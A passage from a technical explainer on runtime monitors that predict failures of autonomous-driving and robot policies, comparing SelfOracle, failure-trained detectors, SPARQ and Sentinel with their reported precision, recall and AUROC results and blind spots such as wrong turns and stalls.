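Waiting for two contradictory plans in a row before raising an alarm makes the alarms more reliable. For Qwen with lane-relative evidence, this raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60. The tests of all these monitors used recorded plans, so they don't show whether acting on the alarms would prevent accidents.

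### SelfOracle and unfamiliar images

Many policies don't write out any reasoning. An early alternative was to check whether the camera images resembled the training data. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, presented SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal driving, the autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones, such as a road in heavy rain at night, badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original image *x* and the rebuilt image *x*′ over all *N* pixel values:

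$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

SelfOracle sets its alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the errors from normal driving. It then uses the value that only a small share of those errors, such as 5%, should exceed. It averages the error over several frames so that a single odd image doesn't cause an alarm.

They tested it in Udacity's driving simulator with three steering networks, and added darkness, rain, snow and fog. To count as correct, an alarm had to come at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These are the results for the autoencoder that predicted the most failures at the 5% setting:

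| Measure | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False-alarm rate in altered conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| False-alarm rate in normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of alarms that were correct, altered conditions | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that threshold.

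SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the failure. Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be because the test tracks had unusual conditions for much of the drive. The detector may have been detecting bad weather more than an approaching crash.

A plan can also be dangerous in a familiar scene. When Yu and colleagues adapted SelfOracle to Alpamayo's camera images, one version flagged three of the nine unsafe plans and 16 of the 91 safe ones. Another flagged no unsafe plans and three safe ones.

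### Detectors trained on failures

A detector can learn from examples of failure as well as from normal driving. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compares both approaches on VAD, a camera-based planner, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. It counts a plan as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human avoided. VAD's plans failed in 1,606 of 5,119 frames.

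They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the detector uses | Trained on failures? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera features | No | 0.50 |
| Novelty of the top-down scene features | No | 0.53 |
| The planner's internal features | Yes | 0.84 |
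| The car's motion, the command and the planned trajectory | Yes | 0.90 |
| Both of the above | Yes | 0.89 |

Novelty was nearly useless here. The best detector needed no access to the network's internals, so an engineer could attach it to another company's planner. Discarding the 20% of plans it rated riskiest lowered the failure rate from 31% to 17%.

But a plan far from the human's path isn't necessarily dangerous, because the car may be driving at a different speed. When the researchers instead looked for plans that passed within a metre of another road user, the detectors' AUROC was only about 0.70.

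Their results for turns are even less encouraging. They looked for plans whose final direction differed from the human's by more than 10 degrees, the closest of their measures to a wrong turn. The best detectors scored 0.92, but the navigation command alone scored 0.80. On sharply curved paths, all of them performed close to chance.

The high overall score is possible because direction errors are much more common in turns. Suppose 18 of 900 plans for straight driving fail and 40 of 100 plans for turns do. A detector that gives every plan for a turn the same high score and every plan for straight driving the same low one has an AUROC of 0.81, although it can't distinguish good plans for turns from bad ones. Anyone testing such a detector should therefore calculate the AUROC for turns separately.

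*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trains a network, SPARQ, to quickly predict the score a slow program would give a plan. The program scores plans against seven ranked rules, with avoiding collisions at the top and progress and staying near the route further down. SPARQ checks 42 plans a second, with 8.1% false positives and 8.5% false negatives on recorded drives.

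SPARQ can account for a road user that the car failed to detect only if a separate perception monitor reports that road user's probable position. SPARQ's training scores come from written rules, so engineers still have to specify what counts as a bad plan.

### Erratic behaviour and confident lack of progress

A policy can fail even when its successive plans are consistent. Sentinel, a monitor for robot arms and mobile robots, uses separate detectors for erratic behaviour and lack of progress. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) designed it for policies that generate a sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then generate a new sequence.

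Successive sequences overlap. If a robot plans 16 actions and carries out eight before planning again, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. Sentinel's consistency check samples many possible plans each time and measures the statistical distance *D* between the old and new distributions for the overlap. It adds up these distances:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} D(\text{old plans}_i,\ \text{new plans}_{i+1})$$

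The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. It compares distributions because a robot may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Two single samples could then differ even though the policy's preferences hadn't changed.

A policy that keeps planning to stand still, or to put an object in the wrong place, can have a low total. Sentinel uses a vision-language model to detect these failures from a video of the attempt so far, a description of the task and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. That would be too slow to prevent a collision, but a lack of progress usually leaves more time.

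In a simulated task where two robots closed a box, the consistency check caught 99% of erratic failures, and the video check caught 77%. In tests where most failures were a lack of progress, the consistency check caught only 44%, while Sentinel, which combines the two checks, caught 93%. But Sentinel also raises the false alarms of both checks. In the box task, it raised an alarm in 13% of successful runs, compared with 6% for the consistency check alone.

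Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair, in ten failed and ten successful attempts. The consistency check detected eight failures and the video check nine. Together, the two checks detected all ten failures, with one false alarm. These experiments don't show how well Sentinel would work in traffic, where a good plan may have to change abruptly because a pedestrian steps into the road.

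### What each detector can see

A confident error is a bad plan that the policy produces steadily, with no sign of uncertainty. Many wrong turns and stalls without throttle are confident errors. The table shows what each method could detect. The entry on sharp turns comes from a driving test, while the others are inferred mainly from the information each method uses.

| Method | Wrong turn | Stall without throttle | Confident error |
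|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing text and plan | Only if the text names the correct branch | Only if the text calls for movement | Misses it if the text contains the same error |
| SelfOracle | Misses it in a familiar scene | Misses it in a familiar scene | Misses it in a familiar scene |
| Advani and colleagues' detector using motion, command and plan | Close to guessing in sharp turns | Not tested separately | Can detect errors similar to those in its training data |
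| SPARQ | Possible, because its score includes the route | Possible, because its score includes progress | Can detect it if the plan breaks one of the seven rules |
| Sentinel's consistency check | Only if the plan keeps changing | Misses it if the plan stays the same | Misses it |
| Sentinel's video check | Only if it knows the route, and probably too late to prevent it | Can detect it if the video shows that the way is clear | Can detect it if the effect is visible |

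The video check is the most promising of these methods for detecting stalls, because its 14-second delay matters less when the car is stationary. It would still need to recognize when the car has a legitimate reason to wait. The simpler progress property triggers after five seconds, but only if the perception software correctly detects that the way is clear.

Wrong turns are harder to detect when a monitor doesn't have the route. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in a highway simulator that conventional safety monitors missed faulty high-level commands, because a car can drive safely and still be unable to complete its trip. The paper's monitor predicts where a command would lead and rejects it if it would make the trip impossible to complete.

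The lane-aware monitor also misses a smooth plan into the wrong street, because it measures the trajectory against the route that fits it best, and the plan stays close to that route. Measuring the offsets from the prescribed route as well would expose the error. But this would amount to repeating the branch check, which an engineer has to specify in advance.
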